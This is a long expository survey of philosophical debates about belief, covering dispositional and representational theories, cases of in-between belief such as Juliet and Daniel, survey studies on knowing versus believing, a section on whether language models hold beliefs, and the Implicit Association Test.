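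Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use dissonance to explain why Geraldine, the mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana, is especially hard on her friend. When she hears about her friend's daughter, two beliefs become active at once, that her son smokes and that he doesn't. The conflict is uncomfortable, and she relieves it by criticizing her friend. Schwitzgebel included the criticism because it is the kind of thing such a mother would do, but his account doesn't explain why.

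They also cite the *sleeper effect*. Someone reads in a newspaper she distrusts that Obama is a Muslim, and rejects the claim. Over time she stops connecting the claim with the newspaper, and finds it more believable. They ask how a disposition could get stronger when nobody exercises it. Other dispositions can do this too, as when a rubber band left in a drawer becomes more likely to snap without anyone stretching it. But changes in the rubber explain this, so the example supports their wider point that changes in dispositions have underlying causes.

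Their own theory combines representationalism with *psychofunctionalism*, the view that we learn what makes a mental state the state it is from scientific generalizations about it, not from common sense. They propose that a belief is a relation to a mental representation, and that we can identify this relation by how people acquire, store and change beliefs. People acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when they meet contrary evidence, and change their beliefs in ways that relieve the feeling. Beliefs also get stronger when people leave them alone, and stronger still when people keep thinking about them.

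Some of these generalizations need qualifying. Schwitzgebel's belief about the phone number faded when he left it alone. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that the belief became harder to access rather than weaker, but they would then need a way to measure strength separately from access.

### Does a disposition explain anything?

Critics of dispositionalism suspect that its explanations of behavior are empty, like that of the medical candidate in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If believing that there is beer in the fridge partly consists in being disposed to go there for beer, we seem to learn nothing from being told that Joe went because of his belief.

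We do learn something from the attribution, because it covers the rest of the stereotype as well as the trip we saw, and any of the predictions it supports could be wrong. But it doesn't explain why the dispositions occur together, or what happened in Joe's head when he got up.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum focus on this second gap. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to go to the fridge likewise needs a mental event to set it off. They allow that dispositions can help us predict behavior, as when we know that someone is conscientious and expect her not to leave dirty dishes in the sink. But her conscientiousness isn't an item in her head that combines with the sight of the dishes to make her wash them.

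A dispositionalist could say that the cause is whatever underlies the disposition, just as a glass breaks because of its structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this reply has a problem whether he means brain states or psychological states. If he means brain states, no pattern in the brain seems to go reliably with a particular belief. If he means psychological states, the obvious candidates are representations, and he has become a representationalist. He also can't easily deny that beliefs cause anything, because he counts drawing conclusions among a believer's dispositions, and drawing a conclusion looks like a causal process.

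Their best illustration is an old card-sorting experiment. People sort a deck faster and with fewer mistakes when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, though both instructions pick out the same cards. Representationalists can explain this by saying that people given the second instruction have to work with a representation containing two negations. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different beliefs about their task, with different dispositions, but needs something besides those dispositions to explain why the second group is slower.

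Schwitzgebel can accept an explanation in terms of representations and still deny that it shows what belief is. Muscles and lungs explain why someone swims well, but being a good swimmer consists in being able to swim well. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this distinction and think that if representations explain the main facts about belief, we should conclude that beliefs are relations to representations.

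The dispute is therefore about whether believing is more like being a good swimmer or like being a tiger. Moore and Botterill point out that an albino tiger doesn't match the stereotype but is still a tiger because of its underlying nature. Schwitzgebel's view is a kind of *superficialism*, on which believing is just having the right surface pattern, whatever produces it. He asks us to imagine aliens who learn our languages, tell stories, make discoveries, and feel surprise and doubt. He thinks we would know they had beliefs without knowing anything about how their minds were built.

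The aliens are a problem for psychofunctionalists in particular. If the aliens calmly gave up their beliefs whenever they met good evidence against them, they would lack the discomfort that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum include in their account of belief. But it would be odd to conclude that such reasonable creatures believed nothing. A psychofunctionalist could answer that the theory is only about human belief, but that would leave open what humans and aliens had in common.

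### Three problems for representationalism

Schwitzgebel also doubts that human minds have the tidy structure that representationalists need. In the Oxford collection *The Nature of Belief* (2026), which he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong, he makes this case in a chapter called *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* His target is what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. In an excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he lists four commitments:

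- *Presence*: someone who believes something normally has a representation with that content.
- *Discreteness*: apart from brief or rare exceptions, a representation is either there or not there.
- *Kinematics*: rational action comes from beliefs and desires interacting because of what they are about.
- *Specificity*: on each occasion, particular representations do the work, and closely related ones do not.

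**The Problem of Causal Specification.** Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. Her action might come from a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, or that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place. If such representations can vary in nine ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion candidates. Specificity implies that some exact set of them caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel finds this as implausible as the idea that exactly one sentence states the cause of World War I.

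A defender of stored representations could say that Cynthia has a single detailed one, perhaps something like a map of the fridge. That would fit Moore and Botterill's view that beliefs come in many formats, including maps, images and remembered smells. But then each belief would no longer have its own stored sentence. And since Cynthia can't attend to everything on the map at once, we could still ask which parts of it influenced what she did.

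**The Problem of Tacit Belief.** Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on forever, but she can't have stored a separate representation for each. Representationalists usually say that she stores a few *core* beliefs, and her *tacit* beliefs are whatever she could quickly derive from them.

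This seems to give people too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and the digits of 112 add up to 4. Anyone who knows the rule can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people don't seem to believe it until they add the digits. Schwitzgebel adds that in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who stored a contradiction would tacitly believe everything. Fragmentation might help if people can't readily combine representations from different fragments.

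He also doubts that anyone could find out which beliefs are core. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring how long people take to answer. They predict, but have not yet shown, that someone who has stored the claim that there are eight planets will confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. They admit that speed alone isn't enough, since retrieving an old password can take longer than working out whether the universe contains more atoms than presidents named Bush. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be very hard to separate such differences from the time people need to process the words.

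**The Problem of Indiscrete Belief.** Beliefs often change gradually. In *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, his lecture slides on the chapter, the philosopher Pascal Ludwig describes two of Schwitzgebel's examples. The first is a series of people running from a committed white supremacist to a committed egalitarian, with racist dispositions gradually giving way to egalitarian ones. There is no obvious place in the series where a racist representation disappears. In the second, a student learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a certain passage, then forgets it bit by bit over several decades.

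Representationalists can say that the student keeps the representation and loses access to it. But if people ever lose representations, this one must disappear at some point. And if the student sincerely says that she has no idea whom Mengzi debated, and usually can't recall it, it is hard to insist that she still has the belief just because a trace remains. Moore and Botterill don't have to, since they distinguish having a representation from what the person really believes. The case is harder to explain for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who describe stored representations as literally believed.

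None of these problems shows that human minds lack representations. According to Ludwig, Schwitzgebel ultimately allows that representationalists may be right about how human minds work, but holds that dispositions make those workings count as belief. Another chapter in the collection rejects both theories in favor of a model-based view that treats belief attributions as idealized but still essential for understanding people.

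### A test case: language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a real case similar to the aliens. They generate statements that Paris is the capital of France, inferences from that fact, and corrections when people deny it. Ludwig argues that they do this without storing a separate representation of the fact, so representationalists must either deny that the models have beliefs or stop requiring stored sentences. His claim about storage is open to dispute because researchers are still studying how the models encode what they have learned.

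Dispositionalists have a difficulty here too, because Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include feelings such as surprise, and it is doubtful that language models feel anything. He uses "belief*" for belief that need not involve consciousness. A system could presumably have a belief* by matching the behavioral and cognitive parts of a stereotype. To find out whether it does, we need to know how well its responses fit together.

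Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this for nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked every model for three estimates of how likely something was and thirteen decisions that depended on that likelihood, such as whether to order the test.

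They then asked whether one number, *z*, could account for all sixteen. They treated *z* as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula for the probability of a yes is

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number αⱼ reflects how readily the model says yes, and βⱼ, which must be positive, reflects how sharply its decision depends on *z*. To take invented values, let αⱼ be 2.77 and βⱼ be 2. The model would then order the test about 16 percent of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.2, and 94 percent of the time when *z* is 0.5.

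To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict others. They scored the predictions by how often these put responses in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of using all the other responses.

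The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision as a probability threshold, as a trade-off between two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet, while the strongest model showed almost no such difference. In a separate test, they had two models reason about a case several times before answering. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning it followed, so some beliefs may be better attributed to a particular conversation than to the model as a whole.

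Juliet would fail this test, because no single number predicts both her arguments and her grading. But the test was easier for the models, because every response was an explicit answer to a question about one uncertain fact. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to Juliet's surprise when a Black student says something insightful. Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions, and they grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

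The results don't settle the dispute between Schwitzgebel and the representationalists either. Smolin and Wilder could predict what the models would do without looking inside them, as a superficialist would expect. But a representationalist would expect the same responses if each model had an internal state that all its answers drew on. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to find such a state, change it, and see whether all sixteen responses changed with it.

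## When words and actions diverge, which shows what a person believes?

Juliet argues that the races are intellectually equal but grades as if they weren't. Philosophers have given five main answers to what someone like her believes, mostly while writing about similar characters of their own. Schwitzgebel applied their answers to Juliet, and he allows that some of them might disagree with how he did it.

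### She believes what she says

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think that people like Juliet believe what they sincerely endorse. In their view, beliefs belong to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Juliet formed her opinion by reading the research, and she would presumably revise it if the research changed. But rereading the research doesn't make her less surprised when a Black student says something insightful. They therefore attribute her surprise to something other than belief, such as habit, association or what Gendler calls alief.

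This argument assumes that opinions and habits respond to evidence in clearly different ways, which Schwitzgebel doubts. Habits can adjust quickly, as when he starts parking in a new lot and soon heads toward it after work without thinking. He also suspects that Juliet's opinion depends less on the research than she thinks. It fits her liberal politics, and he thinks many liberals would be very slow to give it up if good evidence against it appeared.

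Marley-Payne makes a similar case with some invented characters. Rich eats meat and says there is nothing wrong with it. Descriptions of slaughterhouses don't change his mind, but a visit to one would. Sam, a teenager, will listen when his friends tell him that it has become harder to get a job, but not when his family does. Thomas has to read a watertight proof several times before he accepts that there are different sizes of infinity. If belief required immediate sensitivity to all evidence, these three people's attitudes would not count as beliefs. But a baseball fielder who can't say where a ball will land still uses what he sees to run to the right place. If belief required only some sensitivity to evidence, whatever guides the fielder would count as a belief, and Juliet's bias might too. Marley-Payne cites a study in which white students who shared a dorm room with a Black student became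 less biased over time.

Other intellectualists say that beliefs are special because we can combine them freely in our reasoning. Stephen Stich contrasts them with the rules of grammar that we follow but can't state. Suppose a linguist believes that Chomsky is mistaken if English has a certain rule. Even if her brain uses the rule whenever she speaks, she can't combine it with this belief to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

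Marley-Payne accepts the example but denies that everything we can't put into words is like this. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court. He then hit two hard shots to the other side and won the point from Nadal's weak return. He had to combine what he knew about his own abilities, Nadal and the ball much too quickly to deliberate consciously.

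The remaining difference between Juliet's opinion and her bias is one of degree. She could change her opinion in an afternoon if she read the right paper, but she can't get rid of her bias that quickly. This might be a good reason to give the two states separate names, but it doesn't show that only one of them is a belief. Some of Juliet's biased responses are also conscious judgments, for example that a particular student isn't very bright, so even her conscious judgments aren't consistently egalitarian.

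### She believes what her behavior suggests

Juliet's students probably care more about her grading than about her opinions. David Hunter thinks a person can have an *alienated belief*, one she herself judges false or unjustified. He compares this to Harry Frankfurt's account of unwanted desires. Juliet can believe that Black people are less intelligent while rejecting that belief, just as a smoker can want a cigarette while wishing he didn't. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view. If he had to attribute either the racist or the egalitarian belief to Juliet, he would lean toward the racist one because it fits her daily behavior better.

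But it would be very strange for Juliet to say, "I believe that Black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false." This strangeness doesn't refute Hunter, because her sentence might still be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed a similar sentence, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is," which is odd to say but could be true, since people sometimes fail to notice the rain.

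Hunter's definition of belief causes him more trouble, because it refers to what would achieve the believer's goals if the belief were true. One of Juliet's goals is presumably to accept truths and reject falsehoods. If Black people were less intelligent, she would achieve this goal by agreeing that they were, but she denies it. Schwitzgebel concludes that alienated beliefs are always in-between, because the person lacks part of what believing involves. Juliet lacks several of the relevant dispositions, since she also argues against racists and finds their remarks shocking, so it would not help Hunter to reply that one missing disposition hardly matters.

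### Her belief changes with her situation

On Rowbottom's view, degrees of belief like Juliet's and Kaipeng's vary with context, and new information can change them. Suppose Kaipeng, the Stoic, is 0.1 confident that death is bad when he thinks his own death is far off, and 0.9 confident when he thinks it is imminent. On the battlefield he concludes that his death is imminent, so his confidence rises to 0.9 and he trembles. A change of mood might also raise his confidence without any new information, if the noise and smoke frighten him and his fear makes death seem bad.

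Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to describe Juliet's general attitude, such as what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Rowbottom replies that her confidence may stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes and sleeps, and change only when something triggers it, such as meeting someone who isn't white. He suggests that when we ask what a moody person believes in general, we usually mean what he believes when he is calm.

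This is a reasonable way to talk about moods, but it works less well for Juliet. Her belief about race matters most when she is dealing with people of other races, which is when Rowbottom thinks it may change. Describing her by what she believes while mowing the lawn would leave out what her students need to know.

Juliet agrees with the essay on equality even while she undergrades it. Rowbottom suggests that her confidence might be going up and down too quickly for her to notice. This would be hard to disprove, but he concedes that it would be just as hard to distinguish from an odd set of dispositions that stays the same. He claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in cases like Juliet's, and he expects different cases to have different explanations.

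### She believes both

Brie Gertler seems to think that people like Juliet have both beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to say this without qualification, because we can't tell from it when to expect which behavior. If we add that Juliet is egalitarian in debates and biased when she grades, we have described her fully, and he doesn't see what we gain by also saying that she believes both things.

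Fred Sommers distinguishes two ways of believing. We can take a sentence to be true, or we can take the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might. An atheist who prays in a foxhole rejects the sentence "God exists" but acts as if someone were listening. Sommers's distinction may describe some atheists well, but Juliet does more than accept egalitarian sentences. Her shock at racist remarks is as immediate as her surprise at a Black student's insight.

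*Fragmentation* is the view that a mind holds separate bodies of belief and uses them for different tasks. It is a more general way to make sense of contradictory beliefs. Marley-Payne gives the example of someone who can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "-eny" but immediately spells "deny" when asked. She can use what she knows to spell the word but not to find it. A similar division would explain David Lewis's contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street.

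Keith Frankish, commenting on Marley-Payne's paper, proposes two kinds of belief. Juliet has a *reflective* belief that the races are equal, which guides her when she consciously recalls it, and a *non-reflective* belief that they aren't, which guides her the rest of the time. He thinks this is better than separating her words from her actions, since her reflective belief might lead her to campaign for fair grading and her non-reflective one might lead her to remark that a student isn't very bright. The distinction also matters in practice, because arguments are more likely to change reflective beliefs than non-reflective ones, and someone whose reflective belief is the better one should stop and think before she acts.

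Marley-Payne replies that people are divided in more than two ways. A woman might find her way around Brussels with a conscious mental map that she can't put into words. A businessman might make snap judgments about people that he would reject on reflection, even though the snap judgments are more accurate. He therefore proposes that people believe things relative to tasks. Juliet could believe, relative to debating but not to grading, that the races are equal.

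The essay on equality is a problem for this proposal, because Juliet both agrees with the essay's conclusion and underrates its author during a single task, grading. We could divide grading into smaller tasks, but if we keep dividing, we will end up with something like a list of her dispositions. Schwitzgebel also wonders how the parts of a divided mind would communicate and how much they would duplicate each other. Both of Juliet's fragments would presumably have to include information about who her students are and what they wrote.

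### She is in between

The best argument for Schwitzgebel's own answer is that the alternatives have problems. If we say Juliet has only one of the two beliefs, we ignore much of what she does. If we say she has both, or that she switches between them, we have to explain when she acts on each. He thinks we should give that explanation and stop looking for a yes-or-no answer about what she believes.

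Schwitzgebel admits that his answer is also an unnatural way to talk. "In between" isn't very informative by itself, either. Juliet's friends can't learn from it whether they should argue with her or introduce her to brilliant Black colleagues, which is the kind of advice they could get from Frankish's distinction. Schwitzgebel can say that they would learn this from a detailed description of her dispositions, but then most of the useful information comes from the description, not from calling her belief "in between".

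### Intellectualism, pragmatism and Daniel

These answers reflect a broader disagreement about how much a person's behavior matters to what she believes. *Intellectualists* hold that sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke, for instance, held that normal English speakers believe whatever they sincerely assent to on reflection. *Pragmatists* about belief hold that full belief also requires acting and reacting as if the claim were true. Hunter and Schwitzgebel are both pragmatists about belief, although they describe Juliet differently.

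Schwitzgebel illustrates the disagreement with Daniel, a thirty-year-old graduate student in philosophy. Daniel says that low-wage workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid professionals. He argues about this with his right-leaning uncle, makes a point of tipping well, and has no doubt that he is right. But when he tries to be nice to these workers, he sounds forced. He corners a man clearing tables at Denny's to tell him that his job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and they both notice how false it sounds.

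Daniel naturally defers to doctors, lawyers and engineers. If he saw a migrant laborer stretched out in an exit row and an engineer squeezed into a middle seat, he might briefly feel that something was wrong. He usually wouldn't mind if a well-dressed man interrupted a poorly dressed customer in a shop, but he would find the reverse rude. Sometimes he connects with a poor person and listens with real admiration, and afterwards he may feel a little proud of himself.

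Schwitzgebel thinks Daniel's case is *antecedently open*, meaning that the facts allow more than one reasonable way to classify it. He compares this to deciding what counts as a person. We can't reasonably count a coffee mug, but the facts don't settle whether to count a fetus or a conscious robot. When we decide such cases, we express what we think is important.

### The trunk and its branches

Schwitzgebel's argument from this idea, published in its final form in 2021, has a "trunk" and three "branches". The trunk is that philosophers should save their most important words for the most important things those words could plausibly refer to. "Belief" is one of their most important words. He searched the abstracts in an index of philosophy publications from 2000 through 2016 and found 13,480 that contained "belief", "believe" or related words, and 6,497 that contained "judge" or related words.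 He thinks the way Daniel generally lives is more important than what he endorses on reflection, and concludes that we should use "belief" for the general pattern and call the endorsement a judgment.

This only creates a presumption in favor of pragmatism, which the branches support. One branch is about values. If we say that Daniel believes in equal respect, we suggest that he already has what matters most, and Schwitzgebel thinks this is too lenient. Schwitzgebel holds himself to the same standard. If he doesn't treat women as well as men, he says, he hasn't earned the right to claim that he fully believes in their equality.

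Another branch is about what philosophers should study. They use beliefs to explain action in general, and they want to know whether people are justified in what they take for granted as well as in what they say. If "belief" referred mainly to endorsement, much of this work would seem to have a narrower subject than philosophers intended.

The remaining branch of the argument is the worry that intellectualism makes self-knowledge too easy, since Daniel, like Juliet, could determine what he believes without considering how he treats anyone. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument could succeed without one of its branches, and maybe without two.

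### Should values settle the question?

One objection is that we can't find out what is in Daniel's mind by asking which answer would be good for us, just as we can't settle whether whales are fish by asking which answer would be better for whales. Schwitzgebel can reply that everyone can agree about what Daniel says, does and feels, and that he uses values only to decide which part of this to call belief.

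The reply works only if the case is open. A representationalist who thinks beliefs are a natural kind, as tigers are, will say that Daniel either has the right kind of state or doesn't, whatever we want "belief" to mean. The argument is more persuasive against an intellectualist who accepts the whole description of Daniel and thinks nothing else about him is relevant, because she seems to be defending only a way of using the word.

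An intellectualist could also accept that values matter and argue that they favor intellectualism. If Daniel thinks he believes in equal respect, he has to admit that he isn't living up to it, which might motivate him to change. If he thinks he only half believes in it, his rudeness may bother him less. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would react this way, and adds that changing one's behavior isn't always an improvement. Another of his characters, Nancy, says that her underachieving son will soon be a top salesperson but mostly acts as if she doubts it, which may be wise.

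Gendler and Zimmerman have both suggested to Schwitzgebel that Daniel might get defensive if we questioned his beliefs. Saying "Of course you believe this, but look at how you react" might work better. Schwitzgebel cites some evidence that crediting people with virtues they don't fully have helps, and other evidence that frank confrontation can work better. He concludes that the question is open, so the claim that pragmatism improves people is still a guess.

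Finally, an intellectualist could keep "belief" for what people endorse and urge everyone to pay more attention to behavior. Schwitzgebel does not object to this in principle, but he expects philosophers to pay more attention to behavior if "belief", their most important word, already covers it.

### Reporting and predicting

Pragmatism also makes ordinary conversation harder. Schwitzgebel calls a belief attribution *testimonial* when it reports what someone would say and *predictive-explanatory* when it predicts or explains what he does. People usually talk about their own beliefs in the testimonial way. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes that low-wage workers deserve equal respect, the helpful answer is "yes". If he said "kind of", the other person would think he had doubts about the claim.

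But people also use the word in the other way. Daniel's grandmother might ask him whether he really believes it, since he doesn't act that way. Schwitzgebel also imagines Daniel at sixty, no longer in awe of the elite after years of insecure teaching and bad bosses. He could sensibly look back and say that at thirty he didn't believe it deep down, even though he would have said "yes" at the time.

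### What do ordinary people say?

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, surveyed passersby on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus to find out how people without philosophical training would classify such cases. They gave each person one story and one yes-or-no question about either what the character knows or what the character believes. Thirty people answered each version.

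In this study, Juliet is prejudiced against student athletes. She says they are as capable as other students and has seen good evidence of it, but she talks down to them and is surprised when one writes the best essay. Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, but she panics in the exam and writes the correct year while thinking she is guessing. Jamie has just watched a film in which aliens hatch in faucets, and she screams when her friend turns on the tap. Tim keeps insisting that his wife is faithful despite overwhelming evidence. Ben is the driver who forgets about the bridge.

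| Character | What the question was about | Said the character knows it | Said the character believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet | Athletes are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie | Only water will come out of the faucet | 83% | 30% |
| Tim | His wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

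Overall, 77 percent attributed knowledge and 41 percent attributed belief. The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie, but not for Ben and Tim. These results challenge the view, which many philosophers treat as obvious, that knowing something requires believing it. They also count against intellectualism as a description of ordinary usage, because only 23 percent said that Juliet believes what she openly affirms. But participants who thought she was in between had no way to say so, and the researchers didn't ask whether she believes that athletes are less capable. So we can't tell from the results whether people agree with Hunter or with Schwitzgebel.

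Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defended the traditional view. They first asked the same people both questions about Kate, and over half still said that she knew the date but didn't believe it. They then asked whether she believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", even if she couldn't access it. With this and similar wordings, about 60 percent said that she both knew and believed it. The results for the other stories also reversed. This shows that people will accept a sense of "belief" that fits the traditional view when offered it. But the new question comes close to defining belief as stored information, a definition that a representationalist would accept and Schwitzgebel would reject.

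Murray, Sytsma and Livengood found the same pattern in a story about Cassie, a border collie who barks four times when someone asks her what two plus two is. Twenty-eight percent of participants said that she knows the answer but doesn't believe it. Murray and colleagues suggest that belief requires mental assent and knowledge doesn't. This explanation fits Cassie, and also Kate, who thinks she is guessing, but it fits Juliet less well, because she assents to the claim about athletes.

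In another defense of the traditional view, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, distinguish two kinds of belief. A *thin belief* only requires representing something as true and storing it as information. A *thick belief* involves more, such as liking that it is true, avowing it, or promoting plans that make sense if it is true. They describe a politician, Michael, who can explain exactly why it is important to help the poor but does nothing to support an aid bill when it comes to a vote. He thinly believes that the bill is important, but he doesn't seem to believe it in a more practical sense.

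Buckwalter and colleagues argue that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that people who denied that Kate or Juliet believed something were thinking of thick belief. They report from five experiments that people connect knowledge with belief in the way philosophers expect when the question prompts them to think of thin belief.

Schwitzgebel objects to dividing belief into two types because people like Daniel don't split neatly in two and because "belief" without an adjective would become ambiguous. Juliet is also a difficult case for the distinction. She has the information about her athletes and avows it, which is one way to make a belief thick. If most people still deny that she believes it, they must require more than avowal, and the obvious thing she lacks is the habit of treating athletes as capable.

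## Is implicit bias an association, a belief or something else?

Psychologists have spent almost thirty years trying to measure biased reactions like Juliet's in real people. Their best-known tool is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. It times people as they sort words and pictures. An *implicit attitude* is whatever mental state produces the quick, unreflective evaluations that researchers hope to measure this way.

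If Juliet's implicit bias is a belief, she has two beliefs that contradict each other. If it is only an association, like the one that makes people think of pepper when they hear "salt", an intellectualist can say that it doesn't compete with her belief in equality.

### How the test works

Regaço, Harte and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences*, describe a version about flowers and insects. The test taker has a left key and a right key. Category labels stay in the upper corners of the screen, and one item at a time appears in the middle, such as a picture of a tulip or the word "rotten". She presses the key on the side where the item belongs. If she is right, the next item appears about a quarter of a second later. If she is wrong, she sees a red X, and in some versions she has to press the other key before she can go on. There are seven blocks of trials:

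| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 to 40 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6 | 20 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |

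Only blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7 count toward the score. Most people are faster in blocks 3 and 4, when flowers share a key with pleasant words. Half the participants start with the other pairing, because practicing one pairing can slow people down when they switch.

The race version replaces flowers and insects with white and Black faces. Suppose a woman averages 780 milliseconds in block 3, where white faces share a key with pleasant words, and 860 in block 6, where Black faces do. Suppose all her times in those two blocks have a standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, of 250. Subtracting 780 from 860 and dividing by 250 gives 0.32. If she averages 720 in block 4 and 815 in block 7, with the same standard deviation, the result is 0.38. Her final score, called *D*, is the average of the two, 0.35. A positive score means that she was faster when white faces shared a key with pleasant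 words.

Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) introduced this formula in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* after comparing several candidates on data from a public website. Slow responders tend to show larger differences between blocks whatever their attitudes, and dividing by the standard deviation removes most of this effect. Under their scoring method, when someone makes a mistake, the clock can run until she presses the correct key, or researchers can replace the time with her average for correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds. Researchers drop trials longer than ten seconds and exclude people who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since these people were probably just hitting keys.

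The same data show that IAT scores sometimes agree with what people say. In a version about the 2000 presidential election, scores correlated at about 0.78 with stated preferences between Bush and Gore. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked people identically, and 0 that they were unrelated.) The correlation was about 0.36 for race and only 0.17 for age, so we can predict very little about someone's score on the age test from what she says about old people.

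The score is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a score of zero may not mean no preference. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the real neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation above zero, so that the test overstates the share of people with a pro-white preference by about 30 percent. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) defend the usual zero point in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* with an analysis of 36 studies. Second, the standard race test uses pleasant and unpleasant words, but Juliet's bias is about intelligence. Researchers can use other words, but assigning two categories to the same response key is still not the same as making a claim about them. Some have tried labels such as "I want" and "I do not want", but as of 2021 nobody had tried labels with a complicated sentence structure.

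Greenwald and colleagues use "implicit" only to mean that the measurement is indirect, though many people take it to mean "unconscious". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* also uses the word without assuming what the underlying state is. Adam Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict their own results on several IATs surprisingly well, so the state can't be completely hidden from them.

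### Associations and aliefs

Most theorists have taken implicit biases to be associations. When someone associates salt with pepper, thinking of one brings the other to mind, but the association isn't true or false. People usually acquire associations by encountering things together. They can lose them by repeatedly encountering one thing without the other (*extinction*) or by encountering it with something of the opposite value (*counter-conditioning*).

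Mandelbaum (2014) turns this into a test in *Attitude, Inference, Association*. If implicit biases are associations, extinction and counter-conditioning should change them but rational argument shouldn't. Rereading the research on intelligence would then not change Juliet's bias, but looking at pictures of brilliant Black scientists might. She should also avoid telling herself that Black students are *not* slow, since this again pairs Black students with slowness.

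Tamar Gendler's version of the idea is *alief*, an automatic, habitual response pattern that can conflict with belief. Her main example is a glass walkway that extends over the Grand Canyon. A visitor believes that it is safe, or she wouldn't have stepped onto it, but she trembles anyway. According to Gendler, the visitor's alief combines a representation of the drop, a feeling of fear and an urge to get off. The three occur together despite the evidence that the glass is strong. An alief is therefore more than an association between two ideas, but Gendler expects it to change in much the same way, through new habits.

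Schwitzgebel objects that habits often respond to evidence, while avowals often don't. When someone told him that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his automatic reactions to it adjusted. He also points out that logic teachers can spot an invalid argument in a student's homework at a glance, so an automatic response can be sensitive to logic.

These examples show that Gendler can't treat all automatic responses as unresponsive to evidence. But they don't explain why the visitor on the walkway would keep trembling even if we showed her an engineer's report. Learning what "LOL" means is also easier than getting over a fear or a prejudice.

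Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet's bias would eventually weaken if she met enough brilliant Black people, and he cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who claimed that IAT bias against Black people dropped dramatically during Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. That claim was probably too optimistic, because Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek looked at hundreds of thousands of tests from around the same period and found almost no change. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji did find slower changes. In 4.4 million tests that Americans took between 2007 and 2016, average scores moved about 33 percent closer to neutral for sexual orientation and 17 percent closer for race. But different people took the test each year, and we can't tell whether they had responded to evidence or just grown up seeing different things on television.

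### Beliefs, patchy endorsements and traits

Mandelbaum thinks that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs with a sentence-like structure. One of his arguments uses a study by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, in which people learned that someone they disliked also disliked a third person. On an indirect measure, they then evaluated the third person more favorably. If they were only forming associations, connecting the third person with both a disliked person and dislike itself should have made their evaluation less favorable. They seem instead to have reasoned that the enemy of their enemy was a friend.

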